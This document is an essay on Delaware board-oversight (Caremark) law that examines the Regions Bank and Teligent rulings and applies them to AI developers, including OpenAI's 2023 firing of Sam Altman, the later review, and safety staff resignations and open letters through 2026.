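Regions fired Jeffrey Lee, its deputy general counsel, and he said it did so because he had objected to the fees. In his draft complaint, he named the statute and explained which transactions violated it. He wrote that the working group had no power to stop the fees and that an executive had hired a consultant to find ways to replace the revenue. He also alleged that the chief executive, John Turner, had approved a plan in July 2019 to keep collecting the fees.

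The directors had reasons to doubt Lee. Turner regarded him as someone who created problems, and Lee had also accused the bank of discriminating against him by promoting a woman to general counsel. McCormick thought these were good arguments that might eventually succeed, but she could not weigh them on a motion to dismiss. Lee's job had been to identify legal risks, and the audit committee had received his complaint. McCormick inferred that the rest of the board had learned of it too.

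Weinstein, Richter and Ranga point out in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that Delaware judges have often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag because an accusation does not establish wrongdoing. They attribute the different result for Lee's complaint to his former position, the detail in the complaint and the warnings that preceded it.

The directors' retirement dates show how much the complaint mattered. McCormick dismissed the claims against two directors who were on the board when it discussed the USAA order but retired in April 2019, before Lee wrote. Another director, who left in 2020 after the complaint arrived, remains a defendant with twelve others. Lee had described the same fees that the CFPB later penalised, so the complaint easily met the "sufficiently similar" test that many of the warnings in the second Boeing case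 failed.

### Twenty months

Regions settled with Lee on November 15, 2019. Buckley, the law firm hired to review the overdraft practices, sent its conclusions to the audit committee on December 27. That month the committee's chair told the full board that the committee was satisfied with the overdraft project and that changes would take 14 to 18 months. In September 2020 the CFPB served a formal investigative demand. The board's committees discussed it, and the minutes recorded that the bank was cooperating but mentioned no specific step towards compliance. The fees ended on July 14, 2021, about twenty months after Lee's complaint. If the fees came in at a steady rate, Regions collected roughly $80 million of the $141 million in those twenty months.

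The directors argued that they had already decided to change the policy and had only moved more slowly than Brewer wanted. They said delay could never amount to bad faith. McCormick rejected this, writing that "delay can be intentional and a tactic to avoid the consequences of acting appropriately". If directors know a practice is illegal and consciously put off ending it, a court can infer bad faith.

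According to the CFPB, senior executives had decided by July 2019 to end the fees but waited for a new order for settling transactions, which they expected to bring in enough other overdraft fees to replace the lost revenue. Compliance staff told the bank that ending the fees first was less risky, and that regulators would probably expect refunds if it waited. The bank later chose a different settlement order and lost revenue anyway. Lee had described this motive for the delay in his complaint, so the directors had at least heard the accusation while the bank was still charging the fees.

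This is also the weakest point in Brewer's case. The CFPB made findings about the bank and its executives, not about individual directors' intent, and none of the minutes quoted in the opinion show the board choosing to keep the fees for the money. McCormick inferred the directors' intent largely from Lee's complaint and the long delay that followed. That is enough at this stage, but at trial Brewer will need evidence that the directors knew the fees were illegal and let them continue.

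A slow response to a warning can still be honest. McCormick contrasted Regions with McDonald's, where managers had reported to a board committee on new policies, training and a hotline. In a 2024 case about insulin billing, directors had met several times to oversee changes after receiving a government demand for information. Boeing's problem with false stamping lasted at least as long as the delay at Regions, but Zurn saw Boeing's managers trying to fix it. Regions allegedly knew how to stop the fees and postponed doing so to protect its income.

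McCormick's reasoning applies most directly to lawbreaking. An AI developer's directors would find it hard to defend delaying a safeguard to protect revenue if a statute required that safeguard, but easier if only the company's own safety framework did.

### What a law firm's report can prove

The board's main response to Lee's complaint was to hire Buckley. McCormick called hiring counsel a good thing but did not treat it as decisive. If it were, any board could defeat a red-flags claim by commissioning a report, regardless of its contents or what the directors did with it.

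The judge could not tell what Buckley had advised because Regions had redacted most of its memorandum before giving it to Brewer. Companies often withhold legal advice because they can lose the right to keep it confidential once they disclose it. But Regions was asking the judge to count in its favor advice that she could not read. In the Illumina case, by contrast, the court knew that the directors had believed European regulators lacked jurisdiction, according to A&O Shearman. The twenty months would look much less like bad faith if Buckley told the Regions board that the fees were probably lawful, but the memorandum could be the most damaging document in the case if Buckley told the board to stop charging them at once.

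### Nine letters to Teligent

Teligent made skin creams and injectable drugs in New Jersey. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve its products and could refuse if the factory broke the agency's manufacturing rules. McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, lists nine FDA letters between September 2016 and August 2021. In April 2018 the agency rated the main plant minimally acceptable. In September 2019 it changed the rating to unacceptable and warned that it might withhold approvals. Two months later it sent a formal warning letter that described Teligent's products as adulterated, and in August 2020 it found the company's reply inadequate. The last letter listed fifteen potential violations, and Teligent filed for bankruptcy six weeks after receiving it.

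Because Teligent went bankrupt, an administrator now controls its successor and brings the claims on the company's own behalf, so he did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. He also had managers' emails, which stockholders rarely see at this stage. In one exchange before a 2019 inspection, the chief executive said he would almost prefer to put up a wall around one production area. The plant manager agreed that this was the plan and added, "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig." In another, a training manager wrote that she had fought for thorough training and lost.

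No committee of Teligent's board oversaw FDA compliance, and the subject does not appear in the minutes of the audit committee's thirty meetings between 2017 and 2021. In April 2018 a former finance chief sent her successor a law firm's draft of a broader committee charter, but he did not act on it.

### Warnings without their meaning

The board met less than a week after the first FDA letter. Before the meeting, chief executive Jason Grenfell-Gardner suggested including a slide about the inspection. Stephen Richardson, the chief scientific officer, agreed that the board should hear about it but advised against a formal slide, which he thought would suggest that managers knew exactly where they were going. He wanted the two of them "aligned on what we say". Neither the minutes nor the slides mention the inspection. The first recorded discussion came more than a year later, in November 2017,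 when Grenfell-Gardner told directors about another inspection and said he expected no harm to future approvals. According to the complaint, the board also learned of the 2019 inspection findings and the warning letter.

McCormick dismissed the red-flags claim against the directors because managers had decided what to tell them and how to present it. The complaint suggested that the board had not understood how serious the problems were, and directors cannot consciously ignore a danger they do not understand. Teligent's public filings for 2017 and 2018, which the board had authorised, supported this reading because they described a compliant factory. By contrast, the directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug developer whose stockholders had won a ruling on a similar claim in 2019, received detailed information about a crucial drug trial at every meeting.

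Her explanation is more convincing for the early letters than for the later ones. Both of her examples of managers shaping the message come from 2016 and 2017. The FDA sends warning letters only for violations that may lead to enforcement if not promptly corrected, so a director who hears of one has good reason to ask to read it. Failing to ask may be careless without being disloyal, as with the regulator's letters in the second Boeing case.

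The directors of an AI developer could easily receive a similarly incomplete warning. A manager might truthfully tell them that testers had found some worrying behaviour and that engineers had reduced it, but leave out that the company's own rules still barred the release. The directors would then not realise how serious the problem was.

### Why ignorance is not a safe strategy

According to McCormick, a reporting-system claim and a red-flags claim about the same events are often in tension. The minutes that showed Regions had a reporting system also helped show what its directors knew. She called Teligent's arrangements "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". The lack of a reporting system there made it hard to believe that clear warnings had reached the board, but it supported the claim that the directors had never tried to create one.

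Teligent's directors replied that they must have been overseeing FDA compliance because they knew about the letters. McCormick answered that their knowledge showed only that managers might have told the board about particular problems at particular times. As in *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, a board that lets managers decide whether to report a central risk has not met its basic duty.

A board with a respectable system that carried only reassuring summaries might still escape both claims. McCormick narrowed this gap by requiring courts to look for some sign that a system works, and not only that it exists, including whether its design gives directors timely and accurate information. She did not say how much evidence is enough, and did not need to, because Teligent had so little in place.

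Managers who keep bad news from a board can face legal claims. McCormick let a red-flags claim proceed against Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson as officers because they allegedly knew about the FDA problems and failed to report them to the board. She dismissed the claim against the finance chief, whose responsibilities did not ordinarily include FDA compliance. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, concludes that officers may be liable for compliance failures within their own roles. At an AI developer, a safety executive who softens a test report could therefore face a greater risk of liability than the directors who believe it.

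Teligent tried to fix its factory by hiring one consultant after the first letter, a second in 2017 and a third after the 2019 warning letter. Managers had told the board to expect the second consultant to cost $1 million or $2 million, but by late 2019 the finance chief estimated the cost at $3.3 million. Teligent withheld payment, reportedly because it thought the work was poor, and the violations grew worse each year. The complaint attributes these efforts to the company rather than the board, and alleges that directors neither supervised the first consultant nor asked it to attend a meeting. The directors could not use the spending as proof that they had overseen the problem.

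### Before trial

The law firm Reed Smith wrote that the two rulings might signal a change in the law. Weinstein and colleagues also see a broader approach but note that oversight claims have generally survived only when the facts looked egregious. The 2026 Boeing decision supports their more cautious view.

Directors also have several ways to win after a court denies their motion to dismiss. After stockholders of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, won a similar ruling in 2020, the board appointed a new director as a one-person committee to investigate the claims. He concluded that the company should not pursue them, and the court dismissed the case.

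The Regions directors asked for an early appeal, but Chief Justice Seitz (2025), in *John M. Turner, Jr. v. Katherine Richards Brewer*, refused it without deciding whether McCormick was right. Brewer also claims that the directors deliberately broke the law for profit, and McCormick has yet to rule on that theory. The CFPB (2025) terminated its order against Regions two months before McCormick's ruling, but by then the bank had paid the penalty and issued payments to customers.

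Teligent's directors now argue that the administrator's own documents show they had a reporting system. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) refused in August to let them seek judgment on that point without a trial. She wrote that questions of motive and intention usually need live witnesses and that the facts are still in dispute. She did allow the directors to argue that some claims came too late.

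## OpenAI in 2023: officers' complaints and a disputed safety review

The boards of Regions and Teligent allegedly did too little about their warnings, but OpenAI's board acted on its own in November 2023. Two senior officers had told directors that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was misleading people, and several directors believed he had misled them too. The board fired him on November 17 without a full inquiry. Four days later the company agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

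The nonprofit that controls OpenAI then had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

The public learned very little about these events in 2023. Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The main witnesses gave sworn depositions in 2025, and jurors heard testimony at a trial in April and May 2026. The witnesses were recalling events from years earlier, and most had taken a side in them.

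### What the directors knew by November 2023

*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes McCauley agreeing in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the firing. One was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Altman had not mentioned to the board beforehand. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about it, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account agrees with McCauley's on this point.

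Three of the incidents concerned the deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next big model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman also failed to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India conducted without the joint review. And the directors saw screenshots suggesting he had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review.

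The remaining two incidents concerned board membership. The directors had been trying to add an expert in AI safety, and Toner testified that Altman stalled and mostly proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that some at OpenAI read as criticism of the company and praise for its rival Anthropic. McCauley said Altman falsely claimed that she thought Toner should obviously leave the board.

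Toner described further incidents in her deposition. Guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about conflicts of interest in OpenAI's start-up fund, and when he followed up, the directors learned that Altman owned it. Until then, Altman had counted as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He had also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

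In April 2023 Altman and Brockman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board. Altman cited a conflict of interest because a Quora product used other companies' models. Toner replied that this did not meet the test the board had already agreed on, which covered only companies training competing models. She suspected they wanted D'Angelo out because he had become a more active director.

None of these incidents would alarm a board much by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner told the court there was no single cause, and that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. That reading is reasonable, because in most of the incidents the directors either lacked information they needed or risked losing a colleague who asked for it. But a pattern is harder to explain to outsiders than one bad act, and each part of it has to be accurate.

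### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Sutskever told the outside directors in 2023 that he thought Altman was lying to colleagues, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He also sent them a memo about Brockman.

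Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which is relevant when assessing his memo. He testified that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several departures in 2023 gave him that majority. He also held about $4 billion of the company's shares, which he could have lost if it fell apart, though he testified that he had not worried about this.

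Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had given Altman a written list of complaints, including that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). A year later she was one of the board's main sources.

Murati's most serious allegation was that Altman had misinformed her that the legal department saw no need for the deployment safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo. She asked Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that what he and Altman said was "not the same". She then made sure the model went through the review anyway (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered no. She also called the difference between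 the two men "misalignment", a word that could describe a misunderstanding.

The directors had the screenshots in 2023, but the public learned how the episode ended only from later testimony. Sutskever admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. If the other directors didn't know either, they lacked a fact that made the episode less dangerous, though no less troubling as evidence about Altman's honesty.

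### Which model users in India received

Press reports of the trial disagree about what happened in India. At least one combines two incidents McCauley described into one, in which Altman claimed the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review before its launch there. The incidents are separate in the deposition that Heath quotes. A lawyer asked McCauley about a GPT-4 test run in India without review, then about Altman's claim concerning GPT-4 Turbo, and she confirmed each.

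Murati's testimony supports that version, because a model she sent through the review cannot be the one that skipped it. The dates also fit, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, but users in India seem to have encountered Microsoft's Bing chatbot months before its launch in February 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the review was done. She did not think it had been a huge risk, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

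*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, describes the model as an early version of ChatGPT. Two witnesses said under oath that it was GPT-4, and their testimony is better evidence. The discrepancy may have arisen because Bing's chatbot looked and worked much like ChatGPT.

It is harder to establish what Altman did wrong. McCauley complained that he had not told the directors about the test, but she did not accuse him of claiming that anyone had reviewed it. If Microsoft released the model, he may have learned of it late. It would be worse for a chief executive to knowingly keep a skipped safety review from the board than for a partner to skip one because controls were weak. To tell which had happened, the directors needed to know when Altman found out, and they might have learned that from a few days with the release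 records and his emails.

### The firing

On November 16, 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day and removed Brockman from the board. They had not warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, or given Altman a chance to answer.

The directors had spoken at length with Sutskever and Murati, but Sutskever had checked very little of what he gave them. His memo named several people the board might want to talk to. He testified that he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to a colleague who had sat in on Murati's meetings with Altman, and that he did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to do so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him.

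Some of the memo's claims had passed through several people. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not check it with Lightcap or anyone at Y Combinator. He now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

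These admissions damage the memo more than they damage the board's case as a whole. OpenAI's lawyer, who was trying to show that the directors had been careless, was questioning the director who had relied most on what Murati told him. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo knew firsthand, without the memo, that nobody had told them about ChatGPT and that Altman had proposed a large gift to a prospective director.

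Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". That was a reason to work quietly, and perhaps to secure documents before confronting Altman. It doesn't explain why nobody called Kwon after Altman's dismissal, or why the directors had to dismiss Altman before anyone had checked the evidence. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

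### How staff and Microsoft reversed it

The directors' public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples, perhaps to protect Murati and Sutskever or to avoid a lawsuit, so employees could not judge whether the charge was serious. Murati herself pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

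McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. Sutskever said he opposed the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but the talks ended quickly. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit's director can defend that view, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs were at stake.

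By Sunday night the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. They issued another statement, again without examples, saying that Altman's lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman, and more than 750 of them, starting with Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave.

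Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the firing and had not told her staff that her own complaints helped bring it about. Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay and feared the company was falling apart. Sutskever also signed the letter, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. With both of its main sources now asking for Altman's return, the board agreed on November 21 to rehire him. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

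The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI depended on a few hundred researchers and on Microsoft's money and computers. Nadella's offer let the staff leave together and continue their work elsewhere. By investigating for another month, the directors could have found out whether Murati would defend the decision in public, and given Microsoft and the staff a documented reason to accept it, though this would not have removed the threat of a mass departure.

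### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an independent investigation a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview with one of the New Yorker article's two writers. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Their investigation covered the events around the firing, the management and governance issues raised with the old board, and other issues the lawyers found.

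OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, that their first public statement accurately described their reasons, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, "without a full inquiry" and without hearing from Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

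According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The remaining reason was a loss of trust between the directors and Altman.

The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors. It doesn't mention the India test, the three GPT-4 enhancements, the claim about the lawyers or the start-up fund. OpenAI published no evidence with it, and there may have been no full report to publish. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) says the lawyers submitted a report that OpenAI kept private, but according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker's investigation found that they never wrote one. OpenAI's summary is consistent with the New Yorker's account, since it mentions only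 briefings to the special committee.

A law firm can have good reasons to report orally, because a written report may end up in court. But nobody outside can then check the conclusion, just as Chancellor McCormick could not check the legal advice at Regions. McCauley was also concerned because Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled Taylor saying that he and Altman had known each other for a long time. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

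Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI released the summary. According to OpenAI (2024), the company also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and in May 2024 the board formed the Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman.

### Altman's account and the verdict

Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told the court the firing was an "incredible betrayal" he had not seen coming, and that the board had given him little justification. He would not accept that the directors had fired him for lying. According to The Mendocino Voice, he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, an explanation close to the wording of OpenAI's summary. When Musk's lawyer asked if he was completely trustworthy, he first said he believed so and then changed his answer to yes.

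In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI against Musk, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose and its change into a profit-seeking company. Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports. Nobody asked the jury to decide whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023, so the verdict does not settle those allegations.

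### A safety concern or a dispute over candour

There is a good case that the firing was not mainly about safety. WilmerHale reached that conclusion after interviewing the people involved. Murati, who supplied most of the documents, testified that her issue with Altman was "about Sam creating chaos" and not about safety (quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). The one witness known to have assessed the India test considered the danger minor. Several of the incidents, such as the start-up fund and the attempt to remove D'Angelo, could have happened at a company in any industry.

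Half of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, Sutskever wrote that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to safe AGI" (AI roughly as capable as people). Directors rely on the chief executive to tell them which reviews have taken place. If he says three features passed when only one did, they can no longer oversee safety, even if all three turn out to be harmless.

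WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with this. The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and not, it seems, because they thought GPT-4 was dangerous. Some of what he had told them was about safety, which is easy to miss from the summary's wording.

The incidents probably would not have counted legally as red flags. No statute required the joint review, the misstatements were disputed, and nobody claimed that an unreviewed model had hurt anyone. But the directors had enough reason to open an inquiry by the time Toner learned about the missing approvals, months before Sutskever wrote his memo.

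OpenAI's directors went from private suspicion to dismissing Altman with almost no steps in between. They could have suspended him first, as Market Basket's board did before dismissing its chief executive, or kept him in his job while a law firm collected the safety board's approvals and interviewed Kwon. Both options were risky, because Altman might have rallied the staff against a suspension as he did against the firing, and Sutskever expected him to suppress any inquiry he heard about. But the three claims about safety reviews could mostly be checked against written records. If the records had confirmed them, the directors could have shown 750 employees more specific evidence than a sentence about candour.

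## Resignations and public letters by safety staff

Ilya Sutskever sent his 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors privately. Since 2024, many warnings from AI developers' staff have appeared in public resignation posts and open letters. This makes it easy to prove that directors knew of a warning, which is one element of a red-flags claim, because a director can hardly deny knowing about a post that 100 million people saw. The other elements remain difficult to prove because most of these posts and letters described no broken law or particular danger at the company, and some of the best-informed people left without criticising it.

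### Jan Leike's resignation

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours, as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

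In a series of posts explaining his resignation, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that safety had lost out to new products. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Leike ran the team that he said was short of computers, so he was in a good position to know. A director could also have checked that complaint quickly by comparing the team's promised share with the usage records. His claim that products had come before safety was vaguer, but he could have given examples if a director had asked. He joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, before the end of the month. It is not publicly known whether he risked any shares by speaking out.

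Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt* (Fung, 2024) reports that a spokesperson said spreading the team across OpenAI would help the company reach its superalignment goals. Neither reply gave a figure for the computing power the team had received.

### The 90-day review

On May 28, 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's posts, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, led by directors Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Its first task was to evaluate and improve the company's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board.

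OpenAI published the recommendations that September and said it was adopting them. They covered five areas, and the most important change was to make the committee an independent oversight body. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and together with the full board it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The other recommendations covered stronger security, more openness about safety work, more collaboration with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models. Some commitments were vague. On independent testing, for example, OpenAI said it was exploring more opportunities.

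The review gave OpenAI a committee that could question managers without the chief executive in the room, which its board had badly needed in 2023. But the review was not a board inquiry into Leike's complaint. The chief executive, whose priorities Leike had criticised, helped lead the review, and the committee's task was to improve future processes, not to establish what had happened. The published recommendations include nothing on whether the superalignment team got the computing power it was promised.

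The review would probably have protected the directors in court. A board that rebuilds its oversight within four months of a complaint has not consciously ignored the complaint, even if the board never finds out whether it was true.

### How exit agreements keep people quiet

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest over time, so employees who leave early lose the shares they have not yet earned. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could also lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed.

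Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, had already refused to sign the agreement. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

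Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who published the "right to warn" letter in June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously. The Hill quotes their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address them. The signatories asked developers to stop banning criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board and to regulators. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important.

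The letter made a specific claim about the agreements, which any director could have checked by reading the standard exit papers. Those papers concerned the board directly because they affected what it would hear about other problems. The letter did not name a dangerous model or a skipped test, so a board could not have used it to find one.

Terms that make staff forfeit shares for criticizing the company affect who speaks up as well as how many do. A researcher who has worked there for five years has usually seen more than a newcomer, but also has more shares to lose. Those who speak up are therefore more likely to be new, already rich, or so alarmed that they will give up their shares to speak. Directors who hear only from them may decide that the company's critics are inexperienced or extreme, while experienced and moderate critics stay silent to keep their shares.

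A departing employee's silence is just as hard to interpret. Someone bound by a non-disparagement clause will write much the same farewell message whether they were happy at the company or appalled by it. If most of a company's departing staff have signed such clauses, the board can learn almost nothing from a run of friendly goodbyes.

The confidentiality agreements the signers described did not stop them from speaking to the company itself, including its board. A director can therefore usually call a departing safety manager and ask what went wrong without causing that person to breach such an agreement. Whistleblower laws also protect some disclosures regardless of the contract's terms, and they bear on the dispute over three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

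### OpenAI's quiet departures in 2026

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 and held the post since 2024, and his work included testing models for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI was reorganising at the same time, and its safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety.

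Heidecke was probably among the people who knew most about whether OpenAI's tests were good enough. He made no public accusation, and The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) links his exit to the reorganisation rather than to any stated disagreement over safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Mark Chen, the chief research officer, as saying the reorganisation would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

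Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left in July, after less than a year. She had worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with them, and whether machines could be conscious. She was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. The company did not announce her departure and had nobody to replace her, but said several of its teams worked on ethics. She too made no public claim that a board could check. It is not publicly known what shares she or Heidecke gave up.

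Bakalar's exit made headlines, but Sandhini Agarwal's departure the same month may have mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, in one line. In 2025 she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises OpenAI's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. She would probably have known if managers had ever overruled the group.

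OpenAI then reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and divided the work among senior staff elsewhere in the company. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company described this as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

None of this proves that OpenAI's safety work got worse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* makes a reasonable case that the reorganisation could help, because safety staff who work alongside a model's developers can catch problems before the main decisions have been made. But a separate team finds it easier to oppose a release that everyone else wants. Instead of guessing why Heidecke left, directors can weigh these arguments by finding out who now has authority to object to a launch, and whether an objection reaches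 the Safety and Security Committee without first passing through the executive responsible for the launch. Managers at the drug maker Teligent allegedly controlled what the board heard about failed inspections, and an AI developer could get the same result just by changing its reporting lines.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

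Of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy, saved that day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and Saachi Jain, who had just taken over Heidecke's job on an interim basis. They gave up no shares by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

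An OpenAI director could not learn from the letter whether managers had skipped a safety test. The 330 colleagues who signed it had good reason to do so either way, because it concerns a race that no company feels able to leave on its own. Hundreds of people at rival companies signed the same letter. Some of the managers whom an inquiry would have to question also signed it.

The signers also disagreed with one another. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary and wanted only a plan for it. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either models breaking out of test environments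 or machines replacing humanity. The blogger replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it because it won more signatures. Ambiguity may have been the right choice for a petition to the government, but a board cannot investigate a risk that the signers left undefined.

A Delaware court would probably treat the letter as a warning about a whole industry rather than about wrongdoing at one company, much as the court in *Citigroup* treated the public signs of a collapsing mortgage market.

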